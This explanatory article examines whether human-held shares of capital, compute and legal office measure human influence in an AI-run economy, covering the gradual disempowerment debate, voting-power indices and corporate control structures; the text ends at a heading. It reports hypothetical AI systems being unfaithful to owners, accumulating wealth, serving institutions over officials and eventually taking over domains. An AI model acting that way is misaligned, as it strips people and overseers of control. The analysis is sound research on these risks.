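# Human-held shares of capital, compute and legal authority as indicators of influence in AI-run economies

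## What human influence means and why shares of resources are used to measure it

Human-held shares are the fractions of an economy's capital, computing power and legal offices whose recorded holder is a human or a group of humans. They matter most for a possible future in which AI systems run most firms and much of government, while people still own the companies, hold the chips and data centres (together called compute) and serve in the ministries, courts and parliaments. Nearly every register would then show humans in charge. Whether they actually were would depend on what being in charge means, and on whether holding something still gave people a say over what happens.

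The worry behind measuring human influence is gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people step by step, without a seizure of power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea and contrasted it with the more familiar scenario of an abrupt AI takeover.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why large systems such as markets and states broadly deliver what people want. The first is that people steer these systems deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The second is that the systems need people. A government funded by taxes on wages has reason to keep workers healthy and educated, and one whose soldiers and clerks are citizens is limited in how far it can act against the public. A firm has to pay its staff, who then spend the money on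 things they like. Nobody designed this dependence as a safeguard, and it is easy to overlook because it has never been absent.

Once AI does most work and most thinking better and more cheaply than people, a state can live on taxes on AI profits instead of relying on its citizens' labour. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, the version of the paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, warns that such a state would have little incentive to keep its citizens represented. People also become less able to steer society deliberately, because a strike puts no pressure on anyone when nobody needs the strikers' work, and voters have less to bargain with.

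No one has to plan this process. Managers and ministers come under pressure to take people out of the work and the decisions, and those who resist lose ground to those who give in. Losses of human influence in one domain also speed up losses in others. For example, companies that grow rich by replacing people can spend the money on shifting policy and public opinion in favour of more replacement. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be effectively irreversible, and they count it as an existential catastrophe.

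This argument rests on a proposed mechanism, and measuring the loss of influence is one of the tasks it leaves to other researchers. Its strength depends largely on how much people's ability to steer institutions deliberately depends on those institutions needing them. Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes that dependence, arguing that humans who own the capital and hold the formal offices would keep their power as long as AI systems are faithful to them.

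Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while their share of the economy, and their say over it, shrinks. As an invented example, suppose all output today serves human purposes, and then total output grows fiftyfold while the portion serving humans grows fivefold. The average person would be about five times better off, but nine-tenths of output would serve something else. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure what they need to live, for instance because machines outbid them for land and energy. The ICML version of "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that the first could lead to the second, because human flourishing takes substantial resources even on a global scale, and people with no say over those resources could eventually lose them. Income and health statistics would show absolute disempowerment, but they would miss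 the relative form and might even improve while it went on.

### Influence, direction and control

Human influence is how much outcomes would change if humans wanted something different. Direction means that humans actually choose the goals or decisions of a firm, a machine or an office. Control is the legal or practical ability to make or reverse a decision, whether or not anyone uses that ability.

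Suppose a family owns a shipping company in which AI systems set the routes, order the ships and hire the crews. This is an AI-run firm, meaning one in which AI systems take most operating and investment decisions, whoever owns it. The family gives no direction, but it has control if it can dismiss the managing system by a vote, even if it never holds one. It has influence if a change in its wishes would change what the company does, for example if the ships would leave the Arctic once the family came to want that. The ships might leave without any order, because a faithful managing system would detect the change and act on it. They might also stay after a unanimous vote to leave, because the system that carries out the vote applies it narrowly, or because rivals would take the trade and the family would have to reverse its decision within the year.

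Writers on AI use these words in different ways. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which is closer to influence in the sense above. They object that even long discussions of "loss of control" rarely establish what people would be losing, and that writers often confuse losing control over an AI system with losing the ability to shape the world. Either can happen without the other. In their view, people can also lose a good deal of control through systems far short of superintelligence, and without any AI gaining it. They treat control as always belonging to a particular person or group, at a particular level, so a town might keep control of its parks but lose control of its electricity supply.

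Welfare is different from influence, because people can be well fed, safe and entertained without having any say. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a humanity that stays numerous and materially prosperous while permanently losing meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, and adds that formal authority could persist after effective influence had gone. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, gave the example of a turkey that a farmer feeds every day. Each meal looks like evidence of the farmer's goodwill, but the farmer is fattening the turkey for slaughter. Good treatment is therefore weak evidence that people have influence. Poor welfare is also weak evidence that they lack it, since people in full control can make ruinous decisions.

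### What the three shares count

Influence is hard to measure because it concerns what would happen if people wanted something different, and no records show this. Duvenaud named this as one of the big obstacles to an index of disempowerment, since somebody first has to define what it means for a group of people to want something and be unable to get it.

Holdings look far easier to measure than influence. Total capital is everything productive that someone can own, such as company shares, land, buildings and machines. Total legal authority is all the posts that carry a legal power to decide, from town clerk to head of state. Compute is part of capital, so a chip with a human owner counts in both figures. Analysts count it separately because it performs the work in an AI-run economy. Each share is a fraction, so analysts can compare years or countries. Much of the data already exists. Statistical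 offices estimate national wealth, company registers list shareholders, and governments publish who holds which post, though records of compute are thinner.

Measuring holdings also has an advantage over counting how much people use AI. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that many proposed metrics fail to separate uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. Programmers whose AI systems write all their code, for example, have not necessarily lost anything important. A count of holdings avoids this problem because using AI does not itself change who holds what. But because the count ignores use altogether, it also would not change if the programmers stopped understanding the code they shipped.

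These shares don't measure how resources are distributed among people. A human-held share of 100 per cent could mean that everyone owns a little or that a dozen people own everything. The meaning of "human" may also change. Duvenaud imagined a statistic for whether more than a tenth of GDP goes to humans, and then a future in which hybrids of human and machine campaign for the legal status of humans. If they won, the statistic might still look healthy, but it could not show whether the money was going to what Duvenaud called "machine imposters" or to newcomers who deserved their place.

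One confusion needs clearing up before any figures appear. The human-held share of capital differs from the capital share of income, which is the part of national income paid to owners and not to workers. In the United States workers receive about 60 per cent of income, the figure that Kulveit and colleagues use, which leaves roughly 40 per cent for owners in a simple two-way split. Two imaginary changes pull the quantities apart:

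- Machines replace most workers, and people still own all the machines: the capital share of income rises from 40 to 95 per cent, and the human-held share of capital stays at 100 per cent.
- Workers keep their jobs and pay, and entities with no human owner acquire a fifth of all capital: the capital share of income stays at 40 per cent, and the human-held share of capital falls to 80 per cent.

A rising capital share of income therefore shows that income is moving from people who work to people who own capital, not that humans are losing their holdings. This shift may leave most people with less influence even if the human-held share stays the same.

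### Power as resources and power as effect

Political scientists quarrelled over a similar question in the 1950s. The sociologist C. Wright Mills, in *The Power Elite* (1956), found the rulers of the United States by looking at who occupied the top positions in its corporations, armed forces and government. Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, thought that this mistook a potential for the thing itself. In *The Concept of Power* (1957) Dahl proposed to measure power by its effect: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would otherwise not do. Dahl's example was a student who has one chance in a hundred of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request from the professor changes nothing. When the professor threatens to fail the student, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred. With *p₁* for the probability of the act when A intervenes and *p₂* for its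 probability when A does not, the amount of power is

*M* = *p₁* − *p₂* = 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98.

The subtraction matters because compliance alone does not show power. If someone stands on an American street corner and silently commands all drivers to keep to the right, every driver will comply, but the person has no power over them because *p₁* and *p₂* are the same. Influence as defined above works the same way, with what people want in place of what A does. An AI-run economy that produces plenty of what people like is no proof of their influence if it would have produced the same things whatever they wanted.

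Dahl called resources such as money, patronage, constitutional rights and charm the base of power, which is inert until somebody exploits it. The philosopher Peter Morriss later developed this point in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), which treats power as a capacity and describes two mistakes about it. The exercise fallacy equates power with the occasions on which someone uses it, and the vehicle fallacy equates power with the means that give rise to it. The philosopher Anthony Kenny had already illustrated the underlying distinction with whisky, whose power to intoxicate is different from the alcohol, or vehicle, that gives it that power.

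Treating the three shares as influence itself would commit the vehicle fallacy. The LessWrong post gives the example of an AI system that hands someone a remote control for the universe without explaining what the buttons do. That person holds everything but can achieve almost nothing on purpose. Chin and colleagues describe a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook and so goes hungry. Counting the decisions that humans take instead risks Morriss's other fallacy, because the shipping family would score zero even if it could reverse any decision tomorrow.

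Holding resources is not the same as having influence, but shares of resources can still be evidence of it. They would be a fair measure if people who held resources could reliably change outcomes. Through most of economic history, this link has been strong enough for lenders, tax officials and revolutionaries to act on it. AI is a hard case because it could alter the link without changing who holds what. Owners could keep their legal titles but no longer understand the business, or no longer have any manager who would carry out an unwelcome order, and ownership registers would not show the change.

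People who measure poverty programmes have already had to deal with this gap. GSDRC's *Measuring Empowerment in Practice* summarises a framework, tested by the World Bank, that treats people's assets as one influence on their empowerment and grades the degree of empowerment separately. The framework also grades by domain and by level, since someone may have a strong voice in the household and none in the district. In an AI-run economy, a single national percentage for human-held resources may likewise average over places where holdings still bring influence and places where they no longer do.

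### Who has proposed what

Most of the literature on gradual disempowerment does not propose the three shares. Kulveit and colleagues ask for AI's share of GDP and for measures of how far AI takes part in decisions. Their only metric that involves ownership is the pattern of wealth between industries. Their definition of disempowerment nonetheless draws on both sides of the older dispute, since it covers people who can no longer "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". Capital and legal office are used as indicators because of writers on the other side of the disempowerment debate, such as Davidson, who see human ownership and human office as the safeguard. If they are the safeguard, it is natural to track whether humans still hold them.

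Other proposals measure different things. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, published by the research organisation RAND, say that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking the erosion of human agency. They offer their own, which count the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. *Memetic Capture* (2026) proposes an index of human influence over culture, a weighted sum of scores for who makes and selects cultural works, how much people deal with one another, and how diverse the results are. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies individual people in conversation with AI systems. The website *Tracking AI Influence* aims to monitor AI's influence over the economy, culture and society, rather than what humans hold.

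In May 2025, Raymond Douglas, second author of the 2025 paper, described indicators as an open project in *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (Douglas, 2025). The remaining work is to find the relevant features of the world, work out how to approximate and forecast them, account for things that matter but are hard to measure, and avoid setting a target that people learn to meet only on paper. Douglas thinks governments are an awkward audience because they may themselves gain from reducing human influence. Douglas also notes that many attempts to model the future take property rights as given, and does not expect those rights to preserve human influence by default. A data series on ownership shares would rely on the same assumption unless somebody tested it.

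In the interview, which 80,000 Hours recorded in the summer of 2025 and published in January 2026, Duvenaud said that Deger Turan, Jan Kulveit and others were working on a Gradual Disempowerment Index. The index is meant to turn the dispute into questions concrete enough for experts and skilled forecasters to estimate probabilities for. No finished index seems to have appeared since, and no published series tracks all three human-held shares. Anyone wanting these figures for a single country would have to assemble them from wealth statistics, company registers, estimates of who owns the chips, and lists of officials.

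## The argument that owners and office-holders keep their influence

Assembling those figures would be worth the trouble only if holdings bring influence. Several writers have defended parts of the case that they do. In its strongest form it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. When AI does nearly all the work, wages dwindle and income goes to the owners of capital, including the owners of compute.
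2. Humans own the capital and hold the public offices.
3. Owners and officials can have capable AI systems invest and act for them, and those systems do so faithfully.
4. What owners spend and what officials order settles what firms and governments do.
5. So where the human-held shares are high, humans have influence.

If people continue to earn wages, they keep a source of influence that the shares leave out, so the shares understate their influence. If humans lose capital or offices, the shares fall, as they should, provided that the registers record the true holders. But the shares would not fall if agents were unfaithful to the people they act for, or if people's spending and orders no longer changed anything.

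### Where the income goes

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, is the fullest defence of the idea that wages dwindle. It starts from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth concentrates indefinitely unless redistribution or a shock such as a large war interrupts it. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, because capital and labour have been complements. For example, a third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands. As the rich accumulated capital, the return on it fell and wages rose. Owners of capital in developed countries have historically received between 20 and 40 per cent of national income.

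A standard formula shows how much depends on whether machines need workers. If *K* is capital and *L* is labour, then

capital share of income = *aK*^ρ / (*aK*^ρ + (1 − *a*)*L*^ρ),

where *a* sets the starting point. The exponent ρ is negative when capital and labour need each other, and positive when machines can readily stand in for people. Take *a* = 0.4 and equal amounts of both, so that owners receive 40 per cent. Now give each worker a hundred times as much capital. With ρ = −0.5 the owners' share falls to about 6 per cent. With ρ = 0.5 it rises to about 87 per cent, and further accumulation pushes it towards 100.

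Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital has not substituted easily for labour, at least in the United States. They expect that to change once robots and software can do every job or offer a close substitute for it. Some people might still work, such as musicians, but most spending would go to machines. If machines could not do some important work, the people who could do it would become scarce and expensive, and labour's share of income could even rise.

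The essay drew several replies. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) discussed the claim that labour's share will go to zero, and complained of losing track of the separate assumptions, such as how easily machines replace workers and how fast equipment wears out. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that economists writing about AI futures often leave key assumptions unstated, and that some of these are false. Trammell and Patel do state their main assumption, which is full automation, and make no claim about when it will arrive. Their essay therefore supports the premise about wages only for an economy in which AI can already do almost everything, which is also the economy in which anyone would need the indicators.

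### Davidson's lines of defence

Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that humans will stop earning wages. Davidson argues, in notes labelled "very rough", that lost wages do not by themselves shift income away from humans. If AI systems earn nothing, all income is capital income, and it goes to the humans who own the capital. Competition does not require AI systems to own anything either, because an owner can stay competitive by telling an AI system to make as much money as possible and never checking on it.

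Davidson argues that even if AI systems earn and keep wages, competition between them will leave people in control of all the money that anyone is free to spend. Anyone can run another copy of a capable system by renting more compute. As long as a copy earns more than its compute costs, people will start more copies, and pay per copy will fall until it only covers the rent, leaving the AI systems nothing to save.

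One commenter replied that competition also pushes companies' revenue towards their costs, but some still earn a surplus, reinvest it and build lasting advantages. Davidson conceded that AI wages would probably stay slightly above the limit. Even a small margin could matter, because total AI wages would be very large. If AI systems earned 60 per cent of national income and saved a twentieth of their earnings, they would acquire assets worth 3 per cent of national income every year.

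If AI pay stays well above subsistence, Davidson's last resort is taxation. Davidson says governments can "easily" tax AI income at more than 50 per cent and give the money to humans. This is the weakest of the fallbacks. The same commenter expected AI systems to blur the line between what they consume and what they invest, and Davidson agreed that this would avoid the tax. Capital can also leave the country. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal holdings in two countries who puts all new investment in the one with lower taxes. At a 5 per cent return, the investor's holdings there become twice as large as those in the other country in around a decade. At a 100 per cent return, which a fast-growing automated economy might offer, this takes a year. They conclude that taxing capital would need strong international coordination.

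Davidson expects people with formal power over the state to keep it too, even if citizens in general do not. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the dominant countries, which Davidson takes to be the United States and China. If developers have solved alignment, so that AI systems do what people want, each of these leaders can have a truthful AI adviser that warns of approaching disaster. The leaders are few enough to strike a deal, and they meet repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. Davidson guesses that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

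Davidson also argues that handing decisions to AI is not a loss in itself, because humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and well-aligned AI could increase "our effective control of the situation". For example, a finance minister who understands a tenth of the tax code might get much closer to the tax system she wants by leaving the drafting to an AI that understands all of it. If Davidson is right about such cases, people would make fewer decisions but have more influence, so the share of offices they hold would be a better indicator of their influence than the number of decisions they make.

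### Matching any strategy

Alignment researchers had discussed a more general form of the premise about faithful agents for years before this debate. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, supposed that for anything an unaligned AI might do to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures about as much flexible influence, which people can use for whatever they later turn out to want.

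Suppose that AI systems with goals of their own hold a tenth of all resources and put everything into chip factories. People with the other nine-tenths can tell their own AI systems to do the same, even if they don't know how to make a chip, and the split stays at nine to one. If this held in general, the share of capital that people hold today would predict their share of influence later.

Christiano meant the strategy-stealing assumption as something to assume for the sake of argument, and comments on his post point out where it might fail. Wei Dai noted that an AI system that defers to its user has to respect the user's mistakes, while a rival that answers to no human does not. People may also be unable to copy a strategy that is too subtle for them to understand. Christiano replied that the instruction could be broad, such as to make the owner money while ensuring that the owner remains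 in control of the company and its profits. That instruction works only if the AI system can tell what "in control" means to an owner who no longer follows the business. Christiano also worried that people would simply give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time.

Davidson found another gap while trying to build the best case against the notes' own conclusion. Careful owners could copy any investment strategy and keep their fraction of global wealth, but by then that fraction might be under 1 per cent. A minority cannot copy the strategy of winning a majority vote, so if a vote decides how to use a shared resource, the careful owners lose, however good their agents are.

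### The reply from the paper's co-authors

Jan Kulveit, David Krueger and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied in the comments under *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Kulveit thought Davidson's economic case came down to two claims, that everyone owns index funds and that the state taxes AI. He argued that index funds, which hold a slice of every listed company, are a poor fit for an economy in upheaval because much of the new wealth appears in places that no index covers. Davidson answered that people's AI systems could instead pick investments for them, as venture capitalists do today, and that only fairly egregious misalignment would make this fail.

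Duvenaud replied that, even without misalignment, most people in the United States and Canada could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advisers were. Another commenter objected that the same rules would shut out most AI systems. Duvenaud agreed, but thought that the few AI systems inside the successful companies could copy themselves quickly and multiply their advantage. Davidson concluded instead that the rules would concentrate wealth among the humans allowed to invest.

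The obstacle has partly gone since that exchange. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026 after raising a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history*, 2026). It allotted up to 20 per cent of the shares on offer to retail investors (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026). Elon Musk's SpaceX, which presents itself as an AI-focused space company, had listed in June. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing the same month but had not decided on timing (O'Brien, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026).

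Anthropic began trading at a value of $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026). At that value, the retail portion was worth at most about $16 billion, or roughly 1 per cent of the company. Anyone with a brokerage account can now buy more on the exchange, but at a price that already reflects the company's growth while it was private. Trammell and Patel argue that young companies generally do much of their growing while founders, early employees and private backers hold the shares. In the United States, private firms' share of corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent today.

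Kulveit next objected that property rights depend on a state that enforces them, so the state matters more once people live on capital. Davidson asked why it would matter more than it does now, since ownership already depends on it completely. Duvenaud answered that someone who loses their savings but can still work does not starve, whereas a pensioner who loses a pension might. On this view, the law would be as fragile as before, but a single failure would do permanent damage.

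Davidson's tax fallback has the same problem. Kulveit and colleagues argued in the original paper that a government that distributes AI-generated wealth gains economic leverage over its citizens. Human wealth is supposed to constrain the state while the state protects that wealth, but this arrangement fails if both weaken together.

The sharpest disagreement was over whom an AI system in an institution would serve. Kulveit expected such systems to serve the institution rather than the person nominally in charge, who often serves the institution more than they control it. If the American government's AI systems serve the government as a whole, the humans in it end up rubber-stamping the systems' decisions, much as the King does with decisions British officials make in his name. If the systems serve the president personally, the republic becomes a dictatorship, which both the state and its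 citizens would fight.

Davidson asked what would make the systems loyal to the state rather than to its office-holders, and why the office-holders would not foresee this and change the systems' goals. Davidson also asked why systems that did serve the state would not pursue its stated purposes, such as protecting its people. These are fair questions, and Kulveit did not answer them in the thread. But Kulveit's dilemma shows that having a human in every office does not prove that people keep their influence. In a constitutional state, nobody wants government machinery to follow one official's wishes. Human influence there depends on whether elections, courts and legislatures can still change what the machinery does.

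Davidson's whole case rests on the condition that disempowerment requires misalignment. Krueger objected that this establishes very little, because present AI systems are not aligned. Krueger also argued that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years and then let an AI system take over their domain. Davidson replied that a leader with access to faithful AI could hand over to that instead. Krueger expected faithful AI to perform worse, so people under pressure would not choose it.

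Loyal AI agents might still lose to stronger ones, as Kulveit argued in a later post, *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*. Even if everyone had a fully loyal personal AI system, companies and governments would have their own and could pay for far more computing power. A person who sues a large company today faces better-paid lawyers, but both sides still think with human brains, so one clever person can sometimes win. A cheap personal system would probably lose to the company's most expensive one. Corporate systems would also coordinate more easily than millions of personal systems with different goals.

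Kulveit still thinks personal AI systems help at the margin, and does not present the prediction as settled. Kulveit's research group had begun experiments in which AI systems of different strength bargained with each other, but cut them back almost to nothing for lack of money. Until somebody runs them, nobody knows how much a weaker but loyal agent can protect. The post also drew the question of why companies would end up doing things that are catastrophic for their own shareholders, which the disempowerment argument has to answer.

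### A full share in very few hands

Davidson concedes throughout that only "a small fraction" of humans will own significant capital by default, and that the economics points strongly towards concentration of power among humans. Davidson claims that this falls short of disempowering everyone. This version of the argument therefore supports the conclusion that "humans have influence" only in the sense that some humans do.

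In 2023 the wealthiest 1 per cent of Americans owned 54 per cent of the public stocks held by households, the next 9 per cent owned 39 per cent, the next 40 per cent owned 6 per cent, and the poorer half owned 1 per cent. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything, and the highest on record for a country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest that full automation could raise the coefficient for income to about 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate, earned the same returns and paid the same tax rate. The rich tend to save more and earn higher returns, which would push it higher still.

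Suppose a country of 1,000 people starts with this American pattern, with capital spread evenly within each group. The capital of the richest ten people grows by 10 per cent a year and everyone else's by 5 per cent. After 50 years, the ten have 117 times as much capital as they started with, and the others have about 11.5 times as much. The ten's share of the total has risen from 54 per cent to about 92 per cent (54 × 117 / (54 × 117 + 46 × 11.5)). The poorer half's share has fallen from 1 per cent to less than 0.2 per cent, even though their capital has also grown about 11.5 times.

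The table compares this country with some others of the same size. Its third column gives the smallest number of people who together hold more than half of all capital. If votes are proportional to capital, these people form a decisive coalition, a group whose agreement is enough to settle a decision.

| Who owns the capital | Human-held share | Smallest group with more than half | Held by the poorer half |
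|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone owns the same amount | 100% | 501 people | 50% |
| American stock pattern of 2023 | 100% | 10 people | 1% |
| The same pattern after 50 years | 100% | 6 people | 0.2% |
| One person owns everything | 100% | 1 person | 0% |
| Entities with no human owner hold a tenth, people share the rest equally | 90% | 556 people | 45% |

The human-held share is the same for the first four countries, and it ranks the last country below the one with a single owner, though most people would surely rather live in the last. The human-held share of offices has the same flaw. If a dictator replaced every civil servant and soldier with AI, the only remaining office would still be held by a human.

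Davidson sketches a remedy in which the state would tax AI and give everyone some of the proceeds. The law would require people to invest the money and let them spend only the yearly returns, so that they would not depend on a new handout every year. Such a law could move a large part of a country's capital from a few people to millions without changing the human-held share. Anyone who tracks that share therefore also needs a measure of concentration, such as the smallest number of people who together hold a majority of the capital.

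Concentration can be calculated once the distribution is known, but the argument's premises need evidence. No economy has yet automated almost all work, so the claim that wages dwindle remains a forecast. The premise that humans own the capital depends on whether they can keep it as new kinds of capital appear, and on whether the recorded owners are the real ones. In companies, trusts and governments, principals have long delegated tasks to agents, and that record bears on whether agents who know more than their principals stay faithful. The premise that spending and orders settle outcomes can be tested most directly, by finding owners and officials who wanted a different outcome and checking whether anything changed.

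## Why a share of a company is not the same share of control

The smallest group that owns most of the capital shows who could settle a decision only when votes are proportional to capital, and in many companies votes are not. Some people receive the profits, others elect the directors, and still others make the decisions that no contract covers. As long as all of them are human, the human-held share of capital stays at 100 per cent no matter how these rights move between them.

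### The rights inside a share

An ordinary share gives its holder a claim to income, meaning dividends and a portion of whatever remains if the company closes. It also gives a vote, mainly in the election of directors. Control also includes the power to decide whatever contracts leave open, since no contract can foresee everything. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart called this power residual rights of control and argued that owning an asset means having it. Suppose a company rents a data centre under a contract that fixes the price and the power supply but does not mention cooling. If a better cooling system comes on the market, the owner of the building decides whether to install it.

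In a large company, the company itself owns the data centre, and the directors, not the shareholders, make decisions for it. How much shareholders can decide depends on the law and the company's own rules. Under the law of Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, only the board can start a change to the company's charter, whereas British law guarantees shareholders the right to start one. A tenth of a company's shares therefore carries different powers in the two places, though it counts the same in any total of capital.

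*Shareholder Empowerment and Ownership Structure in a Free-Contracting Environment* (Burkart, Miglietta and Ostergaard, 2026) distinguishes a share of a company from a share of control, then examines Norway around 1900, where no company law dictated how shareholders and managers divided control. The researchers read the rules that 85 listed industrial firms had written for themselves. In regions with few wealthy investors, firms had to sell their shares to small investors, and these firms more often let managers decide on borrowing, issuing shares and trading assets. The pattern held after allowing for conflict among shareholders, so the researchers attributed it to small shareholders knowing less about the business. Firms that reserved more decisions for the shareholders' meeting also tended to require a larger block of shares to call an extra meeting, which made the power harder to use.

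### Following control up the chain

Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means made the gap between ownership and control famous in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). They asked who could in practice choose the directors of the 200 largest American companies outside banking. In 44 per cent of these companies, which held 58 per cent of the group's wealth, they found nobody with a large enough block of shares to do so and concluded that the managers were in control. AT&T's largest shareholder owned less than 1 per cent of its shares.

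For decades many economists treated such scattered ownership as normal for a big company. Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer tested that in *Corporate Ownership Around the World* (1999), using the 20 largest listed companies in each of 27 wealthy economies. They looked for anyone with more than 20 per cent of the votes. If that holder was itself a company, they looked for its controlling owner in turn, until they reached a family, a state or a company that nobody controlled. Families controlled 30 per cent of the companies and states 18 per cent, while 36 per cent had no controlling owner. With a threshold of 10 per cent of the votes, the share without a controlling owner fell to 24 per cent. At the 20 per cent threshold, none of the 20 British companies had a controlling owner, but all of the Mexican ones did.

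Stijn Claessens, Simeon Djankov and Larry Lang (2000) examined 2,980 companies in nine East Asian economies and found that more than two-thirds had a single controlling shareholder. Mara Faccio and Lang (2002) found that families controlled 44 per cent of 5,232 companies in Western Europe. Gur Aminadav and Elias Papaioannou (2020) studied listed firms in 127 countries and found that family and state control was pervasive in civil-law countries, while scattered ownership was more common in countries with English common law.

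About a quarter of the controlled companies in the 1999 study had an owner who controlled them through other companies. This arrangement, known as a pyramid, can separate control from income almost without limit. Let one person own 51 per cent of company A, which owns 51 per cent of B, which owns 51 per cent of C. The owner picks A's directors, who pick B's, who pick C's. But the owner's claim to C's income is only

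0.51 × 0.51 × 0.51 ≈ 0.13, or 13 per cent.

Outside shareholders in the three companies have a claim to the other 87 per cent of C but, under simple majority voting, cannot elect a single director at any level. If an entity with no human owner took the top position, a statistician would still record 87 per cent of C's value as human-held, but people's share of control would be zero.

### What a block of votes is worth

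Even in a single company with one vote per share, a shareholder's percentage of the votes can be a misleading measure of their power. Suppose three shareholders hold 50, 49 and 1 per cent, and a motion needs more than half the votes to pass. In 1965 the lawyer John Banzhaf proposed a way to measure each voter's power, as part of an attack on weighted voting in local government. His method lists every combination of voters that can pass a motion and counts how often each voter is critical, meaning that the combination would fail without them.

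Three combinations can pass a motion here: the 50 with the 49, the 50 with the 1, and all three together. A holder is critical to a combination if the motion would fail without their votes. The holder of 50 is critical in all three. The holder of 49 is critical only in the first and the holder of 1 only in the second, because when all three agree, either smaller holder could drop out and the motion would still pass. The Banzhaf index is each holder's share of these five critical positions, which is 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, so by this measure the person with 49 per cent of the company has no more voting power than the person with 1 per cent.

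Small trades change the result a great deal:

| Holdings (per cent) | Banzhaf index |
|---|---|
| 51, 48, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 50, 49, 1 | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 |
| 48, 49, 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

If the smallest holder is an entity with no human owner, the human-held share is 99 per cent in the first two rows and 97 per cent in the third, while that entity's power rises from zero to a fifth to a third. In Banzhaf's own example, the 1964 county board of Nassau, New York, North Hempstead had 21 of 115 votes but could never change a result, because any two of the three larger members could outvote everyone else.

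The index treats every combination as equally likely, which poorly describes shareholders who are relatives or business partners. But it helps explain why La Porta and colleagues set their threshold as low as 20 per cent. If one holder has 20 per cent and a thousand others have 0.08 per cent each and vote as if tossing coins, the big holder needs just over 30 points of support from the others. The big holder can expect about 40, typically varying by little more than one point, and so will practically never lose. Real small shareholders often don't vote, or let funds and AI systems vote for them.

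### Shares with unequal votes

A company can separate votes from income more directly by issuing several classes of share. In the usual dual-class arrangement, the founders' shares carry ten votes each and the public's carry one. A founder who owns 13 of every 100 shares, and all of the ten-vote ones, casts 130 of the 217 votes, or 60 per cent. Meta has such shares, and *Who Will Control AI?* (Renta, 2025) puts the voting power of Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, at more than 60 per cent. Dual-class shares are becoming more common. According to data from the finance professor Jay Ritter, cited in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), 41 per cent of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of share, against about 10 per cent over the previous four and a half decades.

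Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took the separation further when it listed in November 2026. The public could buy only Class A shares, and the company offered 980 million of them at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single Class F share that belongs to a company set up by its seven co-founders and carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters but no claim to income. Class N shares, which mostly belong to business partners, carry the same claim to income as Class A but no general vote. A single Class T share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, elect most of the board.

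Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, drew on the final prospectus for the holdings after the sale, which give this division of rights:

| Holder | Claim to income | General votes | Directors elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' company (Class F) | None | 50.1% | 3 of 7 |
| All Class A shareholders | Most of the rest | 49.9% | Normally none |
| Amazon (Class N) | 14.6% | None | None |
| Google (Class N) | 13.4% | None | None |
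| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Class T) | None | None | 4 of 7 |

The Banzhaf index for the general vote is 1 for the founders' company and 0 for everyone else. Anthropic warns in the filing that Class A holders will generally be unable to affect any outcome "regardless of how they vote". The exception is when most of the founders cannot agree. Their share's votes then divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the public's majority decides.

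The co-founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, together roughly a tenth of the company by Lichtenberg's figures. They have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity. That would cut their claim to income to about 2 per cent but leave the 50.1 per cent unchanged, because the special share lapses only when fewer than three founders have remained in their company for 90 days. Agreements can also separate votes from ownership. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found two irrevocable agreements under which the chief executive, Dario Amodei, votes shares that belong to charities.

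### Boards that answer to no investor

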